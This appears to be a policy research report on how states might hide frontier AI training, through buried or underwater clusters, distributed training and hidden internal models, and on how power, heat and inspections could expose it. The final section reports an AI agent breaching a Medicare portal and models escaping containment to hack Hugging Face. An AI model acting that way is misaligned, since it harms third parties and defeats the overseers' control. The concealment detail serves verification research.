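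Renny Babiarz, a former imagery analyst for the US government, saw at least 100 cranes working across 5 square kilometres. According to UNN's *China builds huge new military command center in Beijing*, he identified "several possible underground facilities" that passages might connect, but said he needed more data. Reporters at the site found guards, a checkpoint and signs forbidding entry, but saw no soldiers. Nobody was advertising property for sale, and official Chinese websites did not mention the project. Both would be odd for a commercial development.

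Even the command-centre explanation is uncertain. Asia Times points out that the army already has a headquarters 100 metres underground in the hills west of Beijing. Hsu Yen-chi, a researcher at a Taiwanese think tank, thinks the new site looks more like an administrative complex or a large training base.

The AGI suggestion comes from Joe Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, mentioned in passing that China might be considering the complex for a giant AGI campus. He set out the argument in a post for his newsletter, *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*:

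- The site is large and could expand, for instance over a nearby golf course. Training works best on one big campus because the chips constantly exchange data.
- A command centre gives a ready explanation for heavy security.
- Satellites cannot see what is underground.
- Nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat.

Webster says his "preliminary, non-specialist review" found "no public evidence of large-scale AI computing facilities" at Beijing Military City. He adds that a government with a covert programme would hide the evidence. That is equally true of every other guarded site in China, and analysts who reasoned this way about Iraq ended up treating secrecy as proof.

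The size of the complex adds little to Webster's case, because an AI data centre needs little room. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, 100,000 H100e would take up about 2 hectares, or 0.3% of the site, and thousands of other places in China are big enough. Meta's campus in Louisiana, which Webster uses for comparison, covers about 2,250 acres. His figure of 92 acres is the floor space of the buildings Meta announced. The popular claim that the complex is ten times as big as the Pentagon also seems to compare land with floor space.

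Webster also describes the command centre as the site's "stated purpose", but China has not stated one, and its embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details. The explanation came from American intelligence, which is watching the construction closely. A supposed nuclear bunker is therefore poor cover, and a dull factory would be safer. The bunker story explains the guards and tunnels, but it draws the attention of the agencies a secret programme would most want to avoid.

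A command centre alone would explain the guards, the tunnels and the official silence, so they barely raise the probability that the complex is also an AGI project.

### What a data centre there should leave in view

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would leave several traces that would be smaller or absent at a headquarters of ordinary size. The cooling estimate in the table is based on Google's cooling towers in Omaha, which Epoch AI measured. Each could remove about 30 MW of heat.

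| Trace | What the cluster would need | What anyone has published about it |
|---|---|---|
| Digging | Halls, access tunnels and shafts | Babiarz found signs of underground building, which also fit a bunker |
| Electricity | About 150 MW, from a high-voltage line and substation or a power plant on the site | No detailed search |
| Heat | About five cooling towers as large as Google's, or another way to remove 150 MW | No detailed search |
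| Chips | Some 12,500 servers with eight chips each, about an eighteenth of China's AI compute | No search |
| Staff | AI researchers, and technicians to keep the cluster running | No search |

Webster looked for "potential data center infrastructure indicators" but does not list them, so his review may have partly covered electricity and cooling. American agencies have probably examined both but have not published their findings.

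Electricity and heat are the most promising traces to check. A few hundred lorryloads of servers would go unnoticed in the traffic of a site with 100 cranes, and technicians could look like any other military staff. Baker and colleagues also suggest asking the companies that supply specialised data-centre parts other than chips. A Chinese military site's suppliers would probably be Chinese, and unlikely to answer.

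The searches may also have come too early to find a working data centre. One begun in mid-2024 would have started up in early 2026 if it took 20 months to build, as Huawei's first building at Horinger did. The Financial Times pictures are a year too old to show it running. Webster's post is undated but mentions a podcast interview from August 2025, War on the Rocks' *Will Slow and Steady Win the AI Race with China?* (2025), so he may also have looked before there was any heat to remove.

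A new picture would be better evidence. Photographing all 600 hectares would cost about $90 at the lowest commercial price per square kilometre, although sellers may require a larger order. A large data centre would be much less likely if the picture showed no substantial cooling equipment. If it showed enough cooling equipment for 150 MW, the command-centre explanation would start to look inadequate, because few headquarters need that much power.

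### Fordow: the tunnels were visible, their purpose was not

Iran hid a uranium enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Its main halls are 80 to 90 metres underground, according to Cotovio and Lendon's *Built inside a mountain and hardened against bunker-busting bombs*. Recent satellite pictures show only five tunnels, a large support building and a wide security perimeter.

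Commercial satellites had photographed tunnel work at the Qom site by 2004, but the tunnel work did not reveal the site's purpose. Paul Brannan, an imagery analyst at the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a Washington think tank, said the site had looked like many other military tunnels. "The Iranian military has hundreds of these around Iran," he told IPS in *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009).

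The American, British and French leaders publicly revealed Fordow on 25 September 2009, a few days after Iran admitted to the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant. The agency visited in October and reported that construction had begun between 2002 and 2004 and resumed in 2006, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. ISIS's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* dates the resumption to between 10 June 2006, when a satellite image showed no activity, and June 2007.

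The public therefore learned of the site five to seven years after digging first began, or two to three years after the second phase began. American officials said in 2009 that they had known about the site for several years, so governments knew about it well before the public did. The plant was not yet enriching uranium when the public learned of it.

The early tunnels at Iran's Qom enrichment site now appear to have been part of its secret nuclear programme from the start. In 2009 Brannan concluded, in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran May Have Been Re-Purposed*, that Iran had probably dug them for its military and chosen them for centrifuges only after March 2005, which was a sensible guess given how common such tunnels were. Israeli agents later stole part of Iran's nuclear archive, which contained tunnel diagrams that match the satellite pictures. ISIS's *Summary of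 Report* describes plans for a military plant that would make enough uranium for at least one or two bombs a year.

An analyst looking at Beijing Military City today is in much the same position as one who saw the Fordow tunnels in 2004. The images show excavation, but its purpose may not be the most common one for such work.

A secret data centre could also finish its work in much less time than it took to expose Fordow. If construction took 20 months and training a model took 100 days, the project would take about two years.

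A buried data centre would be easier to detect than a buried enrichment plant, mainly because of its heat. Iran designed Fordow for about 3,000 centrifuges, which need a few megawatts at most, and a mountain can conceal that much heat fairly easily. A cluster of 100,000 H100s gives off 150 MW day and night. Storing the heat from a 100-day run underground would take about 6 million cubic metres of water, or 2,500 Olympic swimming pools, if the water warmed by 50°C. In practice the operator has to send the heat outside through cooling towers, air shafts or a flow of warm water. Burying the chips hides how many there are and protects them from bombs, but it doesn't reduce the cooling they need.

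### One hundred thousand chips on the sea floor

Cold seawater can remove a data centre's heat without cooling towers. In September 2026 James Teague, Ashmita Rajmohan and Yannick Muehlhaeuser published *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, a paper on whether a state could train a large AI model under water and who would notice.

A few small underwater data centres have worked. Microsoft left a sealed steel cylinder with 864 servers on the sea bed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the cylinder was full of nitrogen and nobody was inside to jostle the equipment. The cylinder drew only 240 kilowatts and had none of the AI chips used for large training runs. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. A Chinese company, Highlander, runs commercial underwater data-centre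 modules off the island of Hainan.

Teague and colleagues consider 100,000 H100 equivalents, which would draw 150 MW, or perhaps 200 MW with denser hardware. At 2 MW per capsule, they would need 75 to 100 capsules spread across roughly 2 to 9 hectares of sea bed. No independently verified underwater capsule has come close to 2 MW, so this layout would require considerable progress.

Power and cooling would be manageable on the sea floor. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and Microsoft's first underwater trial, in 2015, used only 3% of its electricity for cooling. The network is harder to build because the optical cables that connect racks to their nearest switches reach only about 50 metres, so the equipment has to sit close together.

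Repairs are the biggest obstacle. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted roughly every half hour. Software can restart a run or move work to healthy machines, but someone often has to unplug a faulty optical connector or clean a fibre by hand. The nitrogen inside a capsule doesn't prevent those faults. Operators of today's capsules have to raise the whole capsule to repair anything inside it. Subsea Cloud, an American company, says it could do this in 4 to 16 hours but has not demonstrated it at scale. A state could instead install many spare parts and connections, but that would be expensive and slow.

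Teague and colleagues then estimate how easily outsiders could detect the cluster's heat. Moving water carries heat away, so the surface warms by roughly

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of water that mixes).

If the sea's natural temperature variations would hide a rise of up to 0.3°C, a 200 MW cluster 100 metres wide would stay below that limit in a current of at least 0.17 metres per second, provided the water mixes to a depth of 10 metres. Coastal currents are usually faster. Satellites that measure sea temperature accurately tend to have coarse resolution, and clouds often block their view. Infrared images would therefore probably miss the cluster except in shallow or calm water.

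The same formula is also evidence against Webster's idea about the lake. In calm fresh water 35 metres deep, 150 MW of heat would warm the surface by about 0.7°C, or 2.4°C in summer, when only the top 10 metres mix. A shallower lake would warm more. In a Beijing winter, an unfrozen patch might be visible even in an ordinary photograph.

Sound would reveal a site only at close range. The transformers in the capsules would hum steadily at 100 or 120 hertz, more quietly than an offshore wind turbine. A floating microphone could pick this up from perhaps 5 to 20 km away, so the listener would usually have to place it inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at the same frequencies, so the listener would still have to send an underwater drone to see what was there. The drone's sonar could reveal its presence.

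The best clue to an undersea cluster is the ships needed to build and maintain it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the heavy power cables the cluster would need. They normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot a ship that stops doing so. Analysts could also watch the few shipyards that can build large pressure vessels. The builders could plausibly pass off the capsules' power cable as one for an offshore wind farm, but repair ships would then have to keep returning to the same spot.

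Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could do all this only if it valued concealment far above cost and speed, and that it would more likely use a disguised industrial building or an old mine on land. Their estimates are rough, and the sound level alone is uncertain by 15 decibels. But the conclusion depends mostly on the need for repairs, which is well documented from Meta's experience. Better underwater robots could change the conclusion by making those repairs easier.

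### Generating power on the site

Teague and colleagues expect a data centre in a mine to have its own power supply. The site would then need no high-voltage line, which a satellite might photograph, and would stay out of the electricity company's records. Scher and Thiergart think a state could secretly set up hundreds of megawatts for AI, though not easily. They note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing between tens and the low hundreds of megawatts.

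Koopmanschap and Barten go further and call it relatively straightforward to evade power monitoring at any scale by generating electricity off the grid. That may be true of the monitoring itself, but at 150 MW the generators leave conspicuous traces of their own:

- **Diesel** would take about 900,000 litres a day, or 30 large tanker lorries.
- **Natural gas** would need a substantial pipeline, and the turbines need air intakes and exhaust stacks.
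- **Solar panels** would cover at least 750 hectares, more than the whole of Beijing Military City, and need huge batteries for the night.
- **A nuclear reactor** needs little fuel and no chimney, but very few organisations can supply or run one.

Generating power on site with a fuel-burning engine or a nuclear reactor also makes the heat problem worse. An engine that turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 225 MW of heat while producing 150 MW of power. The chips turn that power into heat too, so the site has to get rid of 375 MW, two and a half times as much as if it used the grid. With a typical reactor, the total is about 450 MW.

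A private power plant would add only limited secrecy in China, where the state owns the main grid companies and foreign analysts cannot see their customers' bills. It would mainly remove the need for a visible power line from the grid and reduce the number of utility workers who knew about the site.

Private power generation is also becoming less suspicious. Musk's Colossus 2 openly uses gas turbines, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to become normal because of policies that encourage data centres to generate their own power. A wartime headquarters would have generators too, in case an enemy cut off the grid. But a training cluster's generators would run day and night for months, and an infrared satellite might be able to distinguish them from backup generators, which are cold most of the time.

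## A training run split over many small sites

A government that could not hide 150 MW in one place might divide its chips among hundreds of ordinary buildings, each with too little cooling equipment to stand out in satellite images. The chips would have to train one model together over the internet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this technique keeps improving, frontier training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

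### How separate sites train one model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it does, in a long series of small steps. In an ordinary data centre, all the chips combine their results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections between them.

In distributed training, each site keeps a complete copy of the model. The best-known method, DiLoCo, works like this:

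1. All sites start with the same parameters. Each trains its own copy on different data, typically for a few dozen steps.
2. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends out the difference.
3. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and begin again from there.

The sites can also compress what they send. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a site with 16 H100s would need less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average upload speed of an American home. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and an operator can vary the flow to disguise any pattern, so Rahman expects traffic monitoring to be of very little use.

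Newer versions don't need every site to be working. In Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a central computer merges updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them, and the others catch up later. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year. When the chips were split into 16 independent groups, 86% of the computing time went into useful work, compared with 40% for a single group. Shutting down one secret site might therefore barely slow the rest.

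### What the split costs

Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator that multiplies several losses together. Exchanging updates only occasionally wastes 2 to 10% of the compute, and compressing them wastes about 1%. Averaging copies of the model trained on different data usually wastes the most, from 10% to 85%. This loss grows with the number of sites and is smaller for larger models. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) even cites experiments in which DiLoCo did better than ordinary training in certain settings.

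Memory is a separate problem, because each site has to hold the whole model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which limits the model to about 91 billion parameters. A very long run on such a small model wastes much of its compute. The operator can split a larger model between sites, but the sites must then exchange intermediate results as well, which causes further losses.

Rahman assumes that the operator has two years, a connection of 100 megabits per second, and no more computing power at each site than 16 H100s. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP then takes 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, roughly three times the cost of doing it in one place. Reaching 10²⁶ takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Rahman estimates that the 10²⁶ model would be only as good as one trained in an ordinary data centre with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about the same as GPT-4 in 2023.

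Rahman nevertheless concludes that distributed training could match current frontier models, which seems too strong. Rahman argues that the paper's quality estimate is too harsh, since companies deliberately train small models for longer than the theoretical optimum to make them cheaper to run. But that argument applies to moderate overtraining, and this model's training would exceed the optimum 51-fold.

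The runs that people have actually completed are much smaller:

- In December 2024, Import AI (2024), a newsletter, reported that the largest public distributed run so far had produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters.
- In March 2026, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, described a model with 72 billion parameters. Participants with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips each had trained it over ordinary internet connections. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's conventionally trained Llama 2, but did worse on several other tests.
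- In July 2026, *Agora* (2026) reported a 40-day run by 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards. Their model had 8.6 billion parameters and learned about as well as a centrally trained one.

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a thousandth of the figure for Grok 4. As of late 2026, distributed training works, but nobody has publicly shown that it works near frontier scale. Rahman's estimates of the losses come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, so the results for thousands of sites are extrapolations. Some of the assumptions are pessimistic, and new techniques may reduce the losses.

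### Twenty-six kilowatts, day and night

In November 2026 Dan Parshall of the Canary Institute examined whether the electricity grid could reveal sites with only 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* starts with a simple sum:

16 chips × 1 kW, including each chip's share of the server = 16 kW

16 kW + 60% for cooling ≈ 26 kW

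An average American household uses about 1.2 kW, so the site draws about as much as 20 households, day and night. Cooling could add 30% to 110%, for a total of 21 to 34 kW. Newer chips need less. An air-cooled B200 server with slightly more computing power than 16 H100s would draw about 18 kW.

Parshall thinks private homes are very unlikely to host a site. The site would use at least half the capacity of a typical residential transformer and would probably need a second air-conditioning unit running all year.

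Commercial buildings can easily supply 26 kW, but few use power as steadily as a training site would. Electricity companies measure steadiness by the load factor, which is average use divided by peak use. A typical business closes at night and has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site that never stops has one close to 1. About 943,000 of America's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month.

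If that share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check. The real number could be quite different, because the sample is mostly university and public buildings and leaves out buildings that draw between 25 and 50 kW, where a 16-chip site on its own meter would fall. Still, a site like this would stand out. To make it less noticeable, the operator could run it only half the time, but would then need twice as many chips and sites to do the same work.

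Training can also make power use rise and fall in a regular cycle. In one recorded job, the 16 H100s repeatedly drew about 11 kW for nearly six seconds, then 8.6 kW for four or five. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses this cycle to tell training from other work in a monitored data centre. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

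Parshall could sometimes detect the rhythm further up the grid, but mostly lost it when the load was spread evenly over the three live wires of a commercial supply. Most utility meters also record only hourly or 15-minute totals, which smooth out the rhythm. False alarms would be a serious problem in a national search, since one a day on each of America's 200,000 or so local supply lines would add up to 6 million a month. Average use and load factor are much more practical signs to search for.

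### How British Columbia caught its cannabis growers

An operator could try to avoid the meter by tapping the supply line. Utilities look for this with energy balancing, which compares the electricity entering a line with the amount on customers' meters plus the expected losses in the wires. An unusually large gap suggests that someone is stealing power.

The best precedent comes from British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by 2011, an average of 97 MW. BC Hydro, the provincial utility, put the cost at $105 million a year. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical grower who stole power used 20 to 32 kW for lighting, which implies 3,000 to 4,800 sites. If fans and cooling are included, there might have been only 1,200 to 1,700 sites, each using more power. BC Hydro recorded only 430 to 594 thefts a year before it had smart meters.

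The utility then installed smart meters, and by December 2015 it could compare their readings with those from 9,116 measuring points elsewhere on its grid. BC Hydro says the programme cut theft by more than 80%, although an opposition politician disputed its figures. Theft had been falling since 2012, but BC Hydro only began to add the grid measurements to its search in October 2014, so energy balancing contributed little to the early improvement. Most of that came from smart meters and from analysing data on customers and transformers.

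Other utilities have found smaller loads. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers whose average power use exceeded a threshold, which had fallen to 3.8 kW by 2023, according to court filings. In Dagestan, in southern Russia, engineers cut off the internet in two villages without warning and saw electricity demand fall by 3.2 MW, about as much as 900 cryptocurrency-mining machines use. Cutting the connection might not expose a distributed training site, which can keep computing between data exchanges with other sites.

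Nearly all of these people were stealing electricity or running a business on a household tariff, so the utility had its own reason to look for them. A secret AI site that paid its bills at the commercial rate would cost the utility nothing, so the utility would have no such reason to look for it. Energy balancing would not detect the site either, because its consumption would appear both on the customer's meter and in the total for the line. Someone would have to order a search for unusual load factors to find it.

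China's experience with bitcoin is less encouraging. The government banned mining in 2021 and told officials to look for abnormal electricity use. Researchers at Cambridge found almost no mining in China that August, but in September the country had 22% of the world's bitcoin computing power, which they attributed to underground miners.

### Behind a larger customer's meter

A careful operator would put the chips inside a factory or another facility that uses a lot of electricity. The meter then records only the combined load, and the host's daily changes in demand hide the steady 26 kW. Parshall assumes that this works if the host uses at least five times as much power as the hidden site, and estimates that about 235,000 American facilities are large enough. Inspectors would have to visit some of them at random.

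Suppose the operator has hidden k sites among N possible hosts, and inspectors check a share p of the hosts. Each site escapes with probability 1 − p, so all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that has to equal 0.05, which gives

number of hosts to check ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

With 130 hidden sites, inspectors need to check about 2.3% of the hosts. That is some 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year over two years. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

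The two-year limit exists because a longer run would be overtaken by one that started later with better chips and methods. Rahman calculates that under a treaty that slowed progress sharply, the longest run worth starting would take about 740 days. In that time, 16 H100s working at 40% of peak speed can perform 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 124 sites if splitting it up caused no losses, and 131 with the losses that Parshall expects.

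The table gives his figures for an operator who has a fast connection and as much memory as the model needs.

| Size of run | Sites with 16 chips | Sites with 128 chips | Sites with 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 sites; 24,112 inspections a year | 2 sites; 8,239 | 1 site; 329 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 sites; 2,649 | 18 sites; 1,627 | 1 site; 329 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 sites; 267 | 174 sites; 181 | 12 sites; 77 |

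Bigger runs need more sites, which makes them easier to catch because inspectors have to find only one. Larger sites don't help the operator, since few hosts use enough power to hide them.

Parshall's estimate of 131 sites for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is far lower than Rahman's 4,706. He used a modified version of Rahman's simulator and assumed a connection ten times as fast and no limit on memory. With the treaty's memory limit, his estimate rises to 298. The disagreement does not weaken the case for inspections, because the formula gives only about 75 inspections a year if Rahman's number is closer to the truth.

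Other assumptions could raise the number of inspections needed. If inspectors didn't know how large the hidden sites were, they would need 6,748 inspections a year for the 10²⁶ run. The five-times rule also understates the number, because it assumes that meter readings would reveal the site in every smaller host. Parshall's very simple search for sudden increases in monthly use missed 17 to 26% of the sites in such hosts. Allowing for those misses, and for inspectors overlooking the chips on half of their visits to the right building, would roughly quadruple the 2,649 inspections to about 10,000, which is still only a third of the number OSHA carries out.

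### When the meters belong to a rival

Parshall's numbers describe the United States. He assumes that utilities cooperate, their readings have not been falsified and nobody generates power off the grid. He also excludes data centres and cryptocurrency mines as possible hosts, because a treaty would require their owners to declare them. Without a treaty, an ordinary data centre would be an obvious place to put 16 chips.

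A rival state will not let foreigners read its electricity meters, so the load-factor search, energy balancing and random inspections would work against it only under a treaty that gave inspectors access. Even then, a state-owned grid company could supply false readings. For now, a government can use these methods only to look for secret training on its own territory.

With or without a treaty, each site draws about 26 kW, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs at least 2,000 H100s for two years. For a state outside any treaty, Rahman's formula limits a worthwhile run to about four and a half months at today's pace of progress, so the state would need around 700 of the 16-chip sites instead of 131. But foreign agencies would have no practical way to pick out such small sites from a distance.

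Even a treaty might not provide enough inspections. Rahman notes that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. At that rate, two years of random visits would have about a 2% chance of finding one of 131 sites. Inspectors would need to know where to look, and they would most likely learn that from people.

### More sites, more people who could talk

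A small team in one guarded building can run a large cluster, but a distributed run needs technicians to install and repair equipment at every site. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) predicts that such a network would have tens of thousands of sites, and argues that no operator could be sure that everyone involved would keep quiet.

That number is realistic only for the very largest runs. Parshall estimates up to 33,838 sites for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP under the treaty's memory limit, but only hundreds for 10²⁶. He expects each 16-chip site to need about one repair visit a year, so one or two full-time technicians could look after 131 sites if they were close together. Clustering the sites would put a noticeable load on one part of the grid, but spreading them out would take more technicians. Electricians, internet installers and the hosts' own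 staff might also notice the equipment.

The risk of a leak depends as much on people's loyalty as on how many of them know. Suppose 300 people know enough to give the network away. If each has a 1% chance of talking within two years, the chance that at least one does is 95%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it falls to 26%.

Rahman rates whistleblower schemes as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, because a scheme run by one country cannot easily reach insiders in another. A state could also put its chips in barracks, ministries and state-owned factories, where the people hosting them are used to secrecy.

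MIRI has changed its draft treaty to force an operator to use more sites. The original version limited only the computing power of an unregistered cluster. An operator could have used 50 older A100 chips, which together are about as fast as 16 H100s but have three times as much memory and can therefore train a larger model. The new version also requires registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. MIRI says this makes an operator use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost. Rahman's paper, published a month later, estimates an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

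Finding one site could expose much more of the network, because investigators could trace that site's purchases, staff and internet connections. But operators at the other sites could continue training or remove the chips in the meantime. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate their visits across all suspected sites.

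## Secret work inside known data centres: the United States

A government with access to large commercial data centres can run a secret project on chips in known locations, so it doesn't need tunnels or hundreds of small sites. The United States is the natural place to study this because it has most of the world's AI compute.

American documents describe proposals for a national AGI project, contracts for military AI, and open programmes with classified parts. None shows that the government is running a covert AGI effort.

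### Proposals, contracts and announced programmes

The best-known proposal is a 2024 recommendation to Congress in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's annual report. It called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, with multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and a "DX" rating for AI equipment. DX is the highest priority in the Pentagon's ordering system, and suppliers have to fill DX orders before any others. The recommendation does not mention secrecy, and a DX rating would make secrecy harder, because other customers would notice that their chips were arriving late.

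*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the company Gladstone AI, is also only a proposal. It argues that a national project would need a new data centre, possibly on the scale of a gigawatt, with security built in from the start. Existing sites contain Chinese-made components that could help a spy or a saboteur, and replacing those suppliers would take years. But a gigawatt is about seven times the power that 100,000 H100s need, and the construction of such a site would be easy to see in satellite images. The government could avoid this by using an existing site, but that site would be hard to secure.

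If the US government chose existing sites, it might not have to take over any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept defence contracts and to control who gets essential supplies, including compute. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this without approval from Congress or the courts. A programme set up this way could leave the engineers and chips where they already are.

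The contracts on record are much more modest. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Intercept sued for the documents and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting", and that one contract covers OpenAI's work on classified networks. At about $40,000 for an H100 and its share of a server, $200 million would buy 5,000 chips. All four contracts together would pay for only a fifth of a 100,000-chip cluster.

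The Pentagon openly acknowledges using frontier models for secret work. In September 2026, officials discussed their plan to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and described early use of frontier models tuned for the military (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

Another announcement came closer to secret training. On 30 July 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave (2026) and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans for an AI cloud inside data centres approved for classified information. Spy agencies and the Pentagon could use it to train models as well as run them. The agreement is between the two companies, and their press release names no government contract, site or number of chips. According to the release, the amount of compute would depend on the agencies' needs and federal budgets.

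The largest open programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to apply AI to science. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) puts federal commitments at over $5 billion. That would pay for the servers in a 100,000-chip cluster, but the money is spread over research awards and other support from more than 15 agencies. Some of the work is secret. Scientific American reports that AI will search old results from classified experiments and weapons tests to help maintain the nuclear arsenal. A public programme can therefore provide legitimate cover for classified computing, although nothing suggests that this one conceals an AGI project.

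### The models that companies keep to themselves

American data centres certainly contain AI systems that the public can't see, because companies use their new models internally before releasing them. Before release, they test the model for safety, train it to refuse harmful requests, and make it cheaper to run. OpenAI spent six months on this work before releasing GPT-4. It announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later, so in that case outsiders knew the model existed before its release.

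*Under the Radar*, by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, estimates that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the public ones. If compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, this small lead is equivalent to training with about 1.6 times as much compute, whereas a year's lead would be equivalent to 15 times as much.

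In *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Ashwin Acharya expect the lead to grow. They argue that because AI increasingly does the work of software engineers and researchers, a company that sells such a system also gives its competitors a tool for catching up. The better the system is at AI research, the more the company gains by keeping it private, so the most capable models might never reach the public. Google already had a coding assistant that only its own staff could use.

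The argument is plausible, but companies also have strong reasons to sell. They need revenue to pay for chips, and a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to one that doesn't. A company can also do both. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep a large model to themselves and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to reserve models capable of AI research for internal use, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. These are the opinions of a small group, though its members know the industry well.

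The American government may not know much about these models either. An executive order of June 2026 lets it test powerful models for up to 30 days before a company shares them with other trusted partners. But the scheme is voluntary and covers only models that the company plans to release. The America First Policy Institute says it is unclear whether officials can also test models still under development. It adds that the government has no insight into Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI, because the company has never released a model.

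Safe Superintelligence also shows how easily analysts could raise a false alarm. The purchasing pattern that seemed most suspicious earlier in this report was large chip purchases by a buyer with no product or customers. A private company that plans to build superintelligence before selling anything could fit most of that description, and only its investors would clearly distinguish it from a government front.

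State laws have gaps too. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) warns that a company may be able to avoid rules on deployment by calling a system "research", even if its staff use it every day. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes a common reporting standard for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice. Such reports would give regulators more information about companies, but a government that had enlisted a company in a secret programme could presumably exempt that company.

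### How a hidden model shows itself

Outsiders usually learn about an internal model when its owner chooses to mention it. On 5 October 2026, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted a standard assumption in computer science about the 3SUM problem, which asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero. Most specialists had believed that the time needed must grow roughly with the square of the list's length, but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. In a note on the paper, Vassilevska Williams said that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

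The paper shows that Anthropic had a model capable of this work by early October. It doesn't show when the company finished the model, how much compute it used, or what else the model could do. Without the credit, readers would have had trouble telling whether the proof came from a hidden model, a public model, or two very good computer scientists.

In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the company's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. People outside Anthropic were therefore already using the model. A "non-public" model can be available to only a few engineers or to a large group of partners,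 and a leak is more likely when more people have access.

An AI system's actions can also reveal it when it does something its owner did not intend. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* mentions another incident, in which OpenAI models escaped containment during internal tests and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

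The three-month delay matters because the trace was in someone else's computer system. A victim who finds an intrusion still has to work out whether a person, a public model or an unreleased one was responsible. A breach therefore reveals a hidden capability most clearly when the company admits what happened, and a government would have strong reasons not to admit it.

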